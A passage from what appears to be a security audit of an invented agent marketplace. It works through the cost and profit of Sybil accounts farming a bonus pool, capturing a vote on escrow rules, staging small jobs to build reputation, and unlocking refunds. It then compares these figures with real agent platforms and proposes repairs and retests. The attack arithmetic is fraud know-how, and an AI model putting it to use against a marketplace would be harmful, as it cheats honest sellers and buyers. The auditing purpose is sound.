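The attacker's profit is highest when 500 + n is the square root of 500,000, or about 707, so the best attack uses 207 false sellers. They cost $207 and collect 1,000 × 207/707 = $293, for a profit of $86. Each honest seller's bonus falls to $1.41. In general, the attack is profitable whenever the bonus per honest seller exceeds the price of an account.

The adversary pays for the accounts once but collects every month. If it plans for three months, its best number of accounts rises to about 725, more than the number of honest sellers.

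Even the 207 accounts hold 29% of the votes on the escrow rules. If only 200 of the 500 honest sellers vote, the adversary wins by 207 to 200 and could pass a rule that releases payment an hour after a seller reports delivery. A false seller with no ratings could then submit empty files for five jobs and collect 5 × $18 = $90 after fees, more than it could take when the platform paid advances.

The bonus also undermines the deposit. The 207 accounts can rate one another, so turning one into a trusted seller costs $2 in fees. A $38 deposit would stop an outsider starting from nothing, but it leaves this adversary with $50 − $2 − $38 = $10 for each false seller.

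### What one repair leaves open

The table shows the effect of each repair applied alone. The right-hand column is the first-month profit or loss on 207 accounts, including any bonus they collect.

| Repair | One new false seller | 207 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | gains $37 | gain $86 |
| $50 deposit for advances | loses $13 | gain $86 |
| Payment on delivery, with an honest judge | loses $13 | gain $86 |
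| Accounts cost $2 | gains $26 | lose $121 |
| Bonus in proportion to sales | gains $37 | lose $207 |
| No vote on escrow rules | gains $37 | gain $86 |

No single repair stops both attacks. Deposits and escrow don't protect the bonus, because the false accounts can collect it without taking a job. Charging $2 an account removes the profit from the bonus, but an adversary could still buy 29% of the votes for a net $121 and recover the money with two false sellers under the one-hour rule.

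Paying the $1,000 bonus in proportion to sales makes it unprofitable for an adversary to buy from itself. The bonus is 5% of the $20,000 in monthly sales, so the adversary pays a 10-cent fee on each dollar and collects less than 5 cents. But honest newcomers without sales lose their $2.

The platform can protect the escrow rules by removing them from the sellers' vote, though this also gives honest sellers less say in rules that affect them. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar division, in which human owners set minimum stakes and voting thresholds while agents set the budgets, deadlines and quality standards for particular jobs.

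### Checking the scale against real marketplaces

In the invented market, a false rating costs $1.20, including the account and the fee, which is much more than the 0.27 to 5.5 cents a rating costs on ERC-8004. Claw Earn, where people and AI agents hire one another, falls in between. According to its *Agent Guide*, anyone with a funded wallet can take part, and the smallest job between agents is $3, with a minimum fee of 50 cents. Ten staged jobs would therefore cost about $5 in fees.

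Claw Earn requires workers to deposit 30% of the price of their first job, 20% for the next two and 10% after that. ClawTasks, a similar platform, also requires a 10% deposit, according to besthub.dev's *Clawdbot Evolves*. In the invented market, a 10% deposit on five $20 jobs would be $10, far too little to secure $50 of advances. A 10% deposit can be enough on Claw Earn because the platform holds the payment until the work is done, so the deposit only has to discourage workers from taking jobs and abandoning them.

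The falling deposit rate gives adversaries a reason to stage jobs. If work between an adversary's own accounts counts, three $3 jobs cost $1.50 in fees and cut the deposit on a $100 job from $30 to $10. The *Claw Earn Marketplace* page advises new agents to build ratings on small tasks and then scale up. This is sensible advice for an honest agent, but a false seller does the same thing. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), OKX AI, a marketplace launched in June 2026, also gives each agent one reputation for everything from tiny payments to complex projects. An auditor of OKX AI should check whether a hundred one-cent jobs help an agent win a large one.

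Claw Earn also tries to stop buyers from rejecting good work. It locks 70% of a new buyer's refund until the buyer has approved other work from at least three workers, worth at least twice the locked sum. On a $20 job with a 10% fee, the refund is $18 and the locked part is $12.60. An adversary could release that money by buying $25.20 of work from three of its own accounts, paying $2.52 in fees. With the $2 fee on the rejected job, it would pay $4.52 for $20 of work, unless the platform noticed that the accounts were connected.

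Real bonus pools can be much larger than the invented one. Virtuals, a platform for AI agents, paid builders about $200,000 in a round with 3,421 agents, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtuals experiences 128% growth in agent transactions as Epoch 2 concludes* (2026). That averages $58 per agent. If Virtuals had split the money equally among accounts that cost $1 each, the most profitable attack would have used about 22,700 false agents and taken 87% of the pool.

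Virtuals rewards revenue instead, but The Bitcoin Street Journal reports that some participants still tried to manipulate the programme. The platform responded with a score that favours agents with many different buyers. The programme's payout was about 7% of the $2.8 million in reported revenue. If a platform pays a 7% bonus on revenue and charges a fee below 7%, agents can profit by buying from themselves.

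### What a real auditor would have to measure

Several of the invented figures would be hard to establish in practice, and a wrong guess could reverse the verdict.

| Input | Assumed | If the true figure is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an account | $1 | 10 cents | The best bonus attack uses 1,736 accounts, takes $776 for $174 and wins 78% of the votes |
| Jobs a seller can take before the first complaint counts | 5 | 20 | A false seller takes $200, so a $50 deposit leaves it a profit of $137 |
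| Cheated buyers who leave a rating | All | Half | Cheating one buyer at a time takes $40 on average instead of $20 |
| Proven cheats who lose their deposit | All | 80% | A $50 deposit must rise to $62.50 |
| Honest sellers who vote | All | 40% | 207 false accounts win the vote |

The auditor can find out what accounts cost by trying to buy some, including old ones with good records. Platform logs should show how many jobs sellers have open and how long complaints take. The share of cheated buyers who stay silent is harder to measure, because they leave no record. The auditor could estimate it by contacting a random sample of buyers and comparing their answers with the ratings.

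If accounts cost $3 instead of the estimated $1, the first-month bonus attack is no longer profitable, but a false seller still makes $15. Abolishing advances therefore makes sense even if the account price estimate is far off, but the decision about the bonus might have to change.

### The audit record

On the assumed figures, the marketplace fails, and it should not reopen until all four repairs are in place. Reid and colleagues identify who can apply each control, and the record should likewise list who can make each repair. The operator can make the first three alone, but the fourth needs a judge from outside the marketplace, at an assumed fee of $1 a job.

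| | False seller | Bonus pool | Vote on escrow rules | False buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumption** | Ten good ratings show that a seller is honest | Every account is a separate seller | Every vote has a separate owner | Buyers reject only bad work |
| **Attack** | Stage ten jobs, take five advances and disappear | Register 207 sellers | Pass automatic release, then submit empty files | Keep good work and demand a refund |
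| **Cost** | $13 for the first, $3 for the next | $207 | Nothing beyond the bonus accounts | $1 |
| **Gain** | $50 | $293 in the first month | $90 per false seller | $20 of work per job |
| **Fix** | Pay on delivery | Pay 5% of sales | Operator sets the rules | Outside judge decides disputed and unanswered jobs |
| **Cost to honest users** | $10 of their own money per open job | $2 a month for sellers without sales | Less say in the rules | $1 a job, or 5% of the price |
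| **Retest** | Submit empty files from new accounts, five at once | Trade between test accounts and compare bonus with fees | Try to change the release rule with 207 test accounts | Reject good work, then try to mislead the judge |
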